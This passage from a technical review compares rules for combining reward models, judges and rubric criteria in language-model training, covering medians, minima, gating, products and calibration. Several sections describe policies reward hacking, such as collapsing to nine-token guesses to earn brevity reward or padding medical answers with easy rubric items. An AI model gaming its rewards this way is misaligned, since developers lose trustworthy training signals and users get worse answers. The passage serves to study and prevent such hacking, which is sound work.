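The evidence on quantile averaging is mixed. On survey forecasts of growth and inflation, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that it beat the linear pool, whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. Krüger simulated three forecasters who each saw one of three components of an outcome, and scored the combined forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts. Lower scores are better. When the components were equally informative, quantile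 averaging scored 0.95 and the linear pool 0.96, while a forecaster who saw all three components would score 0.68. Both methods were underconfident, because their shared mean had an average squared error of 2.83, while the linear pool implied a variance of 4.17 and the quantile average 3.5.

Quantile averaging is riskier when the forecasters are overconfident, because it leaves their disagreement out of the combined spread. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested the statistical accuracy of both quantile averaging and equal weighting in 49 expert-judgment studies. At the 5% level, the test rejected quantile averaging in 28 studies and equal weighting in only two. Cooke's test measures only calibration, while a scoring rule also rewards sharpness, so both findings may be right.

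The best evidence for the median comes from epidemic forecasting. From April 2020, more than 50 groups sent weekly forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The hub team's *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2021) reports that occasional faults in individual forecasts distorted both weighted and unweighted means. A simple median was competitive on average and robust to these outliers. In July 2021, a European hub covering 32 countries switched from taking the mean of each submitted quantile to taking the median. In retrospective tests there, the choice between mean and median mattered more than how the models were weighted.

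Even here, the median was not always better than the mean. For cumulative US deaths over the 40 weeks to January 2021, the mean generally did better except in the first ten weeks. Over more than 80 weeks, the median gave better point forecasts of deaths, but the mean gave better interval forecasts of cumulative deaths. The median's advantage probably depends on how often individual models fail badly.

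### Tests with reward models and judges

Five reward models trained in the same way seldom fail as separately as 50 research groups do, and the median has done correspondingly less for them. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules on ensembles of five, choosing the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 dialogue responses. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. These are the results for their largest graders, each from a separate pretraining run:

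| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean produced a higher average reward than the median in all twelve comparisons, which covered both tasks, three sizes of grader, and separate or shared pretraining. The median beat the minimum in eight. Results from reinforcement learning were less consistent. On summaries with the weakest KL penalty, the median of separately pretrained graders reached a reward of 2.43, against 2.37 for the mean and 1.73 for a single model. When the graders shared a pretraining run, the mean reached 2.36 and the median 2.21.

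For yes/no verdicts from an odd number of graders, the median is the majority vote. *OSReward* (2026) tested language models as judges of agents that operate computers. A vote among the three best judges cost several times as much as the best single judge and beat it by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same hard cases.

*EvoLM* (2026), which trains a model to write its own grading criteria, compared five ways of combining five small judges. Averaging their scores gave 37.9% on RewardBench 2, against 46.2% for the best of the five. The paper attributes the lower result to differences in calibration, which scrambled the ranking when the scores were averaged. Majority voting avoids averaging, but it did not come first on any of the three main measures. Adding judges did not improve the training signal.

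With only two judges, the median is the same as the mean. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trims the responses on which two judges disagree most, rather than trimming graders. On the HealthBench medical benchmark, training with either judge alone gave scores of 0.296 and 0.338, and training with their mean gave 0.307. Filtering out about 5% of the responses raised the score from the mean to 0.347. The paper reports results at the best cutoff for each pair of judges and dataset, which probably overstates the method's benefit.

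### Lone warnings, shared errors and coarse levels

The median's insensitivity to a single dissenter is a weakness when the dissenter is right. If Grader 3 has found a real fault in response A, taking the median selects the wrong response. This matters most when graders differ in what they can detect. If only one of five can tell that a citation is invented, the median will almost never reflect what that grader finds.

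The median also fails when most graders make the same mistake. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate dialogue policy against each of five graders, three of the policies wrote about half their responses as lists, compared with roughly 8% of responses in the preference data. A policy trained on the mean of all five did the same. If those three graders overrate lists, the median does too. A lower quantile is inflated only when more of the graders overrate a response, but when all of them do, even the lowest score is too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that the graders' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share.

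Small ensembles also offer few quantiles, and three graders provide only a minimum, a median and a maximum. Software will still return a "10% quantile" of five scores, usually by interpolation. One common formula gives 0.6 times the lowest score plus 0.4 times the second-lowest, so a single extremely low score can lower the result without limit.

### Averaging the lowest scores

A compromise is to average the k lowest scores, which finance calls *conditional value at risk*. This equals the minimum when k = 1 and the mean when k = m. In the running example, the average of the two lowest log-odds is 0.27 for A and 0.62 for B, so B wins and Grader 3's low score for A affects the result.

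The average of the lowest scores changes more gradually than a quantile does. In the earlier example, eight of ten graders gave a response 2 and two gave it −1. The second-lowest score is −1 and the third-lowest is 2, so moving up one rank changes the result from negative to positive. The average of the lowest two scores is −1, of the lowest three 0, and of the lowest five 0.8.

The rule can also be interpreted as a worst case, in which an adversary weights the graders to make the score as low as possible but can give no grader more than 1/k. The adversary then puts a weight of 1/k on each of the k lowest scores. The soft minimum instead penalizes the adversary for uneven weights.

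Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk when the scores have heavy tails, because estimates of the soft minimum then become unstable. Conditional value at risk still gives little protection against a grader that scores far too low. If it averages the lowest two scores, a drop of 10 in the lowest score reduces the result by 5. A developer could discard the lowest score and average the next two, but that rule would again ignore a problem that only one grader detects.

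## Combining graders of different qualities

The rules so far treat disagreement as a sign that some grader is wrong, but two graders can disagree and both be right if one scores helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The same is true of the criteria in many *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks a response against. A weighted sum of such scores sets the rate at which a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a response that gains 0.3 in helpfulness can lose 0.7 in harmlessness and keep the same total. The graders' accuracy records can't show whether that rate is right, so most arguments for one pool over another don't apply here.

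The rate may also differ from the one the developer chose. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equally weighted criteria can contribute unequal gains even when the judge correctly separates satisfied from unsatisfied criteria. Suppose a judge scores one criterion 0.9 when it is satisfied and 0.1 when it isn't, and scores another 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, satisfying the first raises the reward four times as much as satisfying the second.

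Pooling does suit some rubrics. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats criteria as indicators of one underlying quality, much as exam questions may all test the same ability. Its model estimates that quality from the pattern of verdicts, giving more weight to criteria that better distinguish the current responses. On hard criteria in medicine and science, this gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over a baseline trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The approach would not suit helpfulness and harmlessness, because the helpfulness of an answer to a dangerous request is not evidence that the answer is safe.

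### The probability of being good on every count

A developer who wants responses to be good on every count can ask how probable that is, which turns the problem back into one about probabilities. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a combining rule from this question:

1. Call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is sigmoid(r(y) − r_ref).
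2. Aim for a policy that samples from the starting policy's good responses. By Bayes' theorem, its probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y). Raising the last factor to the power 1/beta lets the developer control its strength.
3. The optimal policy for a reward u under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/beta). The two policies match if u(y) = log P(good | y).
4. With several qualities, require the response to be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.

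The combined reward is therefore

u(y) = log sigmoid(r₁(y) − r₁,ref) + … + log sigmoid(rₘ(y) − rₘ,ref).

In their example, one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Adding the raw scores gives a tie, because the odds multiply to 81 for both responses. The probabilities of beating the reference on both qualities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 when beta is 1 and about 395 when beta is 0.1.

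Suppose the three graders in the running example score three different qualities, all of which are required. A's probabilities multiply to 0.22 and B's to 0.30, so B ranks higher. The multiplicative pool ranked A higher, but it treats the three numbers as evidence about a single claim.

The transformation also shifts training toward a response's weaker qualities. A small rise in a raw score raises the transformed score by 1 − p times as much, where p is the current probability of beating the reference. For the unbalanced response, a small rise in the weak quality's raw score therefore raises its transformed score 55 times as much as an equal rise would for the strong quality.

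The choice of references now sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting policy's own responses, which they lowered to the 75th when they combined the two in reinforcement learning. Raising a reference works much like raising a weight. If the helpfulness reference improves by 2 points, a response that used to beat it with probability 0.9 now does so with probability 0.55, and a small further gain in helpfulness raises the combined reward 4.5 times as much as before. Someone still has to decide what level of helpfulness is enough, though that may be easier than deciding how much helpfulness a unit of harmlessness is worth.

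The experiments used a 220-million-parameter reward model for each quality, helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. A response won if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model. The transformed sum won more often in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the policy had moved little and had few chances to hack the reward models, so rewarding responses for being good on both qualities seems to have helped in itself. But the test somewhat favours the transformed sum, because the winning condition is close to what it maximises. Someone willing to trade a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness might prefer the weighted sum's responses.

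### How much depends on independence

Without the independence assumption, the probability that two claims are both true is at most the smaller of their probabilities and at least their sum minus one (or zero, if that is negative). The range is 0.80 to 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.44 to 0.45 for the unbalanced one, so the balanced response has the higher probability however the judgements depend on each other.

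Dependence between criteria matters more when the list is long. If twenty criteria each have a probability of 0.95, their product is 0.36, which is the probability that all of them hold if they are independent. If they are not, the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.95. The upper limit is always the lowest probability on the list, so the minimum is the right rule when anything that passes the hardest criterion also passes all the others.

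The premise concerns judgements of one fixed response, so it can hold even if helpful responses are more harmful on average. It fails if a rater's general impression of a response influences every rating, which psychologists call the *halo effect* and have documented in people since 1920. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for this effect in twelve language models that scored student essays. When a model produced all its sub-scores in a single call, a common impression influenced them, and scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. There was no credible evidence that the models were more prone to it than trained human raters. That is only mildly reassuring, because the rule's premise is about human judgements.

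The effect matters because multiplying the scores counts one impression several times. If a poor first impression lowers the scores on five criteria from 0.9 to 0.8 each, their product falls from 0.59 to 0.33. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for this reason. Longer rubrics probably make the problem worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that every added dimension creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

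### When the combining rule causes the hacking

The way graders' scores are added can spoil training even if every grader is accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) names this failure and defines it as a case where every policy with the highest combined reward has a lower true reward than some other policy.

In their model, a policy chooses between an easy behaviour and a hard one. The easy one aims at a secondary reward, such as brevity, and the hard one at a primary reward, such as correctness. With probability η, either behaviour earns both rewards. Otherwise the easy behaviour is certain to earn the secondary reward, while the hard one earns the primary reward only with probability ρ. A *symmetric* rule gives the same credit for either single success, so the easy behaviour's expected reward is higher by

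(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one success − credit for none).

An idealised version of GRPO then provably converges to the easy behaviour from any starting point, provided η and ρ are below 1. Suppose ρ is 0.9, η is 0.1, and the true reward is 0.9 times correctness plus 0.1 times brevity. The policy converges to the easy behaviour even though its true reward is 0.19 and the hard behaviour's is 0.83.

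The theorem is not very surprising, because a rule that rewards brevity as much as correctness will produce brevity. A developer who valued the two equally would be satisfied with that. The more useful part of the result is that even a policy that starts out favouring the hard behaviour drifts away from it.

The theorem assumes that one success gives a higher combined reward than none. This excludes taking the minimum, since the minimum of 1 and 0 is 0, but allows the log-sigmoid rule. With yes/no rewards, each transformed reward takes only two values, so the sum rises by the same amount with each success, as a plain sum does. GRPO's rescaling then makes the two sums identical.

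To test this, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4, 1.7B model | Pass@4, 4B model | Mean tokens, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 |
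| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Correctness, with a floor under brevity | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 |
| Gating | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 |

Nine tokens leave room only for a guess at the answer.

Taking the minimum also failed, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The minimum gives a long correct solution zero, the same as a wrong one, and the untrained 4B model gave a short correct response only 0.3% of the time. Before it learned to solve problems briefly, the policy probably learned that short guesses sometimes get a reward.

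A small weight on brevity fails because GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If every response to a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only because of brevity, and the division makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. Standardising each reward separately before adding them did no better.

*Constrained training* maximises one reward while keeping the average of another above a floor. Instead of fixing the second reward's weight, it raises the weight when the average is too low and lowers it when the average is high enough. In this experiment, the floor required half the responses to be short. Once the policy passed the floor, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the policy never recovered, presumably because it was by then producing too few full solutions to learn from.

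This is weak evidence against constraints in general, because the experiment did not try the obvious way to protect correctness, which is to set the floor on correctness itself. The same method kept accuracy above 0.6 on two Llama models, compared with 0.77 for training on correctness alone. A more basic limitation is that the floor applies to an average, and an average harmlessness of 0.95 allows one response in twenty to be as harmful as possible.

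When a model is trained on a sum of rewards, some of them can quickly take over. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weight to accuracy, format and length on mathematics problems. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Their solution still sums the rewards but gives more weight to any that is lagging, unstable or stagnant. Average accuracy across three benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with these adaptive weights.

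### Gating and products

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is a *gate*, which pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ).

With λ at 1, the gate gives a wrong answer 0, a long correct answer 0.5 and a short correct answer 1. Unlike the minimum, it still rewards an answer that is correct but long. On the 4B model, the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for equal weights. That is about 5 points lower than training on correctness alone, but the responses were 44% shorter.

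To decide which reward should control the gate, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least. In every setting, that was correctness. The method assumes that one reward deserves priority, and they leave cases with several primary rewards to future work. It also benefits when a program can check the primary reward. A gate controlled by a fallible reward model would still let through responses the model overrates.

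Scores can be combined by multiplying them, without choosing one as the primary reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts with a reward equal to helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety earns 0.27, while a partial answer that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.5.

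Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives zero to both a useless safe answer and a helpful dangerous one. OpenAI's helpfulness grader reduces this problem by giving credit for well-explained refusals and safe alternatives. In a controlled comparison with training on refusals, OpenAI's method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety similar on other prompts. The comparison changed the whole safety-training method, so we can't tell from it how much multiplying the scores contributed.

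### Easy criteria and critical ones

Easy criteria in a long rubric have the same effect that brevity had in the mathematics experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria held out from training, which test whether the response gets the main decision right. One response to an emergency didn't mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters in.

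A reminder to stay hydrated can earn as much reward as a correct decision about urgency, and is much easier to produce. The paper measured this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed remedy sorts the criteria into a few groups and adds a group's weight to the score only if all its criteria are met. The expected gain from meeting one criterion is then proportional to the chance that the rest of its group is met. For example, in a group of three where each of the other two is met half the time, independently, meeting the third adds a quarter of the group's weight on average. With this grouping, naming an item was no longer an effective way to raise the score.

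Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding conditions that void it, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score to 36.8. A variant that kept the sum but made answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. All of these scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so the policy can gain by writing more.

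Other designs keep the sum and protect only certain criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the total to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with criteria that depend on others, as when a response explains the dose of the wrong drug. It reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is in doubt. This beat a plain sum by up to 15.5%, and also beat a hard gate, which cancels the credit outright.

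### What the weighted sum does better

Some criteria do trade off. A research summary that covers nine topics out of ten is better than one that covers six, and a rule that gives both zero does not reflect the difference. On ResearchQA, a benchmark where breadth is the goal, the grouped rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 61.1 and the weighted sum scored 62.9.

A strict conjunction also gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a policy satisfies each of twenty criteria 80% of the time, independently. Only 1.2% of its responses satisfy all twenty, so there is a 91% chance that none of eight sampled responses does. All eight then receive zero reward and provide no learning signal for GRPO. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the medical criteria into one all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses received identical rewards.

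Strictness may not be what helped. In the same study, strict groups scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, but giving partial credit within each group scored nearly as high (36.3), as did asking the judge for one overall score on the original rubric (36.7). So the paper doesn't claim that strict conjunction is better. In each of these versions, no criterion earns a fixed amount by itself.

Strict rules also penalize good responses heavily when the judge makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of satisfied criteria, with independent errors, a response that meets five essential criteria loses its whole reward 23% of the time. Under an equally weighted sum, each mistake would reduce the reward by a fifth.

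The choice of weighting rule matters much less when the qualities rise and fall together. Yuan, Fan and colleagues also trained on open-ended requests, where the scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated. Adaptive weights scored 79.5 in that test, and fixed equal weights scored 78.9.

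## Are the scores on one scale, and calibrated?

Weights and gates both require points from different graders to be comparable. Graders can differ in their zero, so one scores every response to a prompt higher than another. They can also differ in their unit, so one spreads the same responses over a wider range. To be calibrated, graders must share a zero and a unit, and their scores must also match how often people agree with them.

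### What a constant does to each rule

Suppose Grader 1 scores response A at 2 and response B at 0, while Grader 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. Each grader's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant, so Grader 2 could just as well have learned scores 5 points higher or lower for both responses.

| Added to Grader 2's scores | Mean (A, B) | Minimum (A, B) | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | tie |
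| +5 | 3.5, 3.0 | 2, 0 | A |
| −5 | −1.5, −2.0 | −5, −4 | B |

The mean favours A by 0.5 in every row. The response with the higher minimum changes, although neither grader's preference does. After the upward shift, Grader 1 gives the lower score to both responses, and after the downward shift, Grader 2 does. In both cases the rule follows a single grader, determined by an accident of training, even though the developer believes it takes the more cautious of two opinions.

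The variance penalty has the same problem. With λ at 0.5, A leads by 0.125 before any shift and by 3.9 after the upward shift, but trails by 3.6 after the downward one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that putting graders on a common scale across a whole dataset doesn't remove their offsets on particular prompts. If two graders agree on the differences between responses to a prompt, but one scores every response 5 points higher, their scores for each response still have a variance of 6.25.

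A difference in unit between graders can change which mean is higher. If Grader 2's scores are three times as large, B gets 3 from that grader instead of 1, and its mean of 1.5 is higher than A's mean of 1.

### Repairs for the zero and the unit

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero with a training penalty, η × (r⁺ + r⁻)², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and η is small. Adding C to both scores changes their sum by 2C, so the penalty pushes each pair of scores to centre on zero. Different graders get the same zero only if they train on the same pairs and the centring carries over to new prompts. Two poor responses end up centred on zero just as two good ones do, so zero doesn't mean "acceptable". Graders trained on labels for single responses, such as factual or not factual, don't need the penalty because each label already fixes the level of a score.

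Subtracting each grader's score for one reference response, as in the running example, removes the constant exactly and needs no retraining. The choice of reference doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses, but it can affect how the minimum ranks them. With B as the reference, A gets 2 and −1, so its minimum is −1 and B wins with 0. If A is the reference instead, B gets −2 and 1, so its minimum is −2 and A wins with 0. Under the minimum, the reference beats any response that at least one grader scores below it. That may be what a developer wants if the reference is a trusted default answer, but it makes little sense if the reference is an arbitrary sample. Subtracting each grader's average score over many sampled responses is less arbitrary.

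Z-scores also standardize the unit. The developer subtracts each grader's average score and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on a separate set of responses. This assumes that one standard deviation represents the same amount of quality for every grader, which is doubtful. A grader that can barely distinguish good responses from bad should give log-odds close to zero, so its narrow spread correctly reflects how weak its evidence is. If its spread is a quarter of another grader's, z-scoring quadruples its influence relative to that grader. Z-scores computed over the whole dataset also don't remove the offsets on individual prompts.

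*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends learning the conversion from a common target when the raw scores don't have a consistent unit. One way is *isotonic calibration* on held-out data, which finds the function that best predicts labelled outcomes from the score, assuming only that a higher score never predicts a worse outcome. It needs labelled responses that resemble the ones the grader will judge. The fitted function usually has flat steps, so responses with different raw scores can tie in best-of-n selection. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the input should be a score difference, because the raw score includes an arbitrary constant that can vary between prompts, which makes it a poor predictor across them.

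### Standardising each reward within a group

Rewards can also be put on one scale in GRPO, which standardises the total reward within each group of responses to a prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object that this discards information. With two responses and two yes/no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. GDPO standardises each reward separately before adding them, so a response that wins on both gets 1.41 instead of 0.71. It then standardises the sums across the whole batch to keep their overall size stable.

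Dividing the total reward by one number changes how much a prompt counts in training, but not the rewards' relative weights. The reward with the largest scale can then dominate that number. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026) with four responses and three rewards, one reward accounts for about 91% of the total's variance.

Standardising each reward separately changes the relative weights, because a reward with weight w and standard deviation s within the group gets an effective weight of w/s. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, seven are short, and correctness and brevity earn one point each. A correct long answer then ties with a wrong short one. After standardising, correctness is worth 2.0 and brevity 3.0, so the wrong answer scores higher. The developer did not choose these relative weights, and they will differ for the next prompt. In a group of two, a meaningless difference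 of 0.01 on one reward counts exactly as much as the difference between right and wrong on another.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report better results than GRPO in tool use, mathematics and coding, with accuracy on competition mathematics up to 6.3 points higher. Separate standardising can help in the tool-use task because correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so a plain sum gives format little influence. Liu and colleagues also warn that an easy reward may dominate regardless of the weights the developer sets, as brevity did in the previous section's experiments even after separate standardising.

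### When equal gains make the ranking worse

Rubrics have the same problem, as the previous section's example of two equally weighted criteria showed. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's *gain* as the difference between a judge's average score for responses that satisfy the criterion and its average score for those that don't. For Mistral-7B, a small judge, the gain averaged 22 points across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9.

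The obvious repair made the judge's rankings less accurate in the study. It rescaled every criterion so that unsatisfied responses averaged 0 and satisfied ones averaged 1, using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have. The share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another.

To explain the fall, the study splits the difference between two responses' total scores into three parts:

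1. The average gain times the difference in the number of criteria satisfied, divided by the number of criteria. This part always favours the better response.
2. The effect of unequal gains, which helps when the better response satisfies the high-gain criteria and hurts when the worse one does.
3. The noise left over in the judge's scores.

Equalising the gains removes the second part but enlarges the third. If two criteria both have noise of 2, but one has a gain of 10 and the other a gain of 1, rescaling both to a gain of 1 reduces the first criterion's noise to 0.2 and leaves the other's at 2.

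A more basic reason not to want equal gains is that even a perfectly calibrated judge would have unequal ones. Where a judge can't distinguish responses that meet a criterion from those that don't, its calibrated probability hardly varies between responses, so the gain is small. The expected number of satisfied criteria is the sum of their calibrated probabilities, whether or not the criteria are independent.

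Unequal gains still caused ranking errors. The Mistral judge ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains helped the better response, and 86% when they hurt it. To limit the effect of any one extreme score, the study clips all scores to an interval estimated from each group of responses. Clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings from 75.3% to 77.2%, and from 14.9% to 16.1% on the second dataset. With a larger judge and equal weights on a held-out split, however, raw scores did slightly better than clipped ones, at 81.6% against 81.0%. Clipping made a larger difference in training. On a writing benchmark, a model that started at 43.3 reached 45.8 when trained on raw scores and 52.2 when trained on clipped scores, averaged over three runs.

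### Measurements of calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of forecasts in its bin.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured how well calibrated reward models are on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence tracks correctness less well on these tasks because a small mistake can ruin an answer.

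Some of the correlation is probably arithmetic. A grader that always reports 95% confidence has an ECE of 25% if it is right 70% of the time, but only 4% if it is right 91% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that training cut a judge's ECE from 26.7% to 10.6%, and that a further method cut it to 5.2%. But accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91% over the same steps, so the judge's confidence may not have become a much better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

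Studies commonly find that prompted judges are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines this in 14 models on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) finds that a linear probe on the judge's internal activity gives better-calibrated confidence than asking the judge to state its confidence, and uses about a tenth of the compute.

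The worst figure comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), which passed a reward model's raw scores through the sigmoid and got an average probability of 0.90 for answers that were correct 47% of the time. This test is rather unfair, because the raw scores contain an arbitrary constant and the model wasn't trained to predict correctness. On RM-Bench, which consists of preference pairs, the same model, after calibration on 100 labels, had a better Brier score (0.079) than the judge the paper proposes (0.160).

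Training labels may contribute to bad calibration. Hahami and colleagues note that a 51% preference and a 99% preference often become the same hard label. They suggest training with the Brier score, but both it and the logarithmic score are strictly proper, so switching between them would not by itself restore the information lost in the labels. Recording the strength of each preference would preserve that information.

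### Calibration on the responses that training produces

All these figures describe fixed sets of responses, and training changes the responses. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general point that a judge calibrated on one distribution of comparisons may not be calibrated on another, because errors that cancel out in the first may not cancel out in the second. Suppose a grader gives 0.7 both to answers written as lists and to answers written as prose, when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.8. If the two are equally common, the overall true rate is 0.7 and the grader is calibrated. If training makes 90% of the answers lists, the overall true rate falls to 0.62 while the grader still gives 0.7.

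Even unlimited data of the original kind wouldn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that a reward model that can't match human judgment everywhere is trained to fit the starting policy's responses as well as it can, but a different fit would be best for the later policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the old comparisons at intervals, weighting each one by how much likelier the current policy is to produce both responses than the starting policy was. This improved the final policy for summaries and for chat. But if each response in a pair has become 20 times likelier, the pair counts 400 times as much as before, so a few comparisons can dominate the fit. They discuss flattening the weights to reduce this problem, though this introduces some bias.

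Agnihotri and Kapoor provide one of the few measurements of calibration during training. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added layer that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 answers from four other models, froze it, and used it to train a small model on mathematics problems for 100 steps. On the 25,600 answers the small model produced, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same language model calibrated the same way but without the added layer. The judge with the added layer was slightly underconfident throughout training, and its calibration showed no sign of drifting.

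On problems that the small model mostly failed, the same judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. Its correction had been fitted on problems of mixed difficulty and was wrong for a set in which most answers fail. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats poor transfer between tasks as a failure separate from reward hacking, one that can occur without any optimisation against the judge. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's tests, a correction fitted on mathematics improved their judge in four other domains but made the plain language model worse in all four.

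Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. The small model scored 76.8% after training with the better-calibrated judge and 75.5% with the other, a difference within the noise. Training on the true answers gave 76.9%. In 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, so the judges' ranking could make little difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor were testing their own company's product, with one run per reward. Also, 100 steps may be too few for a policy to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

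### Whether finer scores justify elaborate pooling

Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, find that whether a developer with well-scaled scores should replace the average with a learned rule depends on how fine-grained the scores are. They asked 39 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and used the answers of up to 20 of these people to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the answers and pulled the result towards a typical distribution. The other was a small neural network trained on past questions.

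| Scale | Reduction in people needed to match averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | very little (about 17 people instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

Averaging predicts how many people will answer 3 or less using only whether each person answered 3 or less. The network can also use how far below 3 an answer was, and can learn that a particular person is always harsh. A yes/no answer doesn't contain this detail. With measures closer to reward-model training, the saving shrank to 29% on the 5-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale. The network also needs extra answers to learn from, and in one example, counting them reduced the saving from 29% to 20%.

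Kagrecha and colleagues point out that several large projects collected preferences on scales with many points, then reduced them to two or three categories before training a reward model. The lesson for graders is to keep scores fine-grained and to consider a learned rule only if there are labels to train it on. But the study was of people, not graders, and part of the network's advantage came from learning which people score harshly. Calibrating each grader separately would capture some of that advantage, so a learned rule may add less for graders that are already calibrated.

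### What each rule needs, and how to check

| Rule | Shared zero for each prompt | Shared unit | Calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote between two candidates | no | no | no |
| Mean of raw scores, for ranking | no | yes | no |
| Minimum, median, soft minimum, variance penalty | yes | yes | no |
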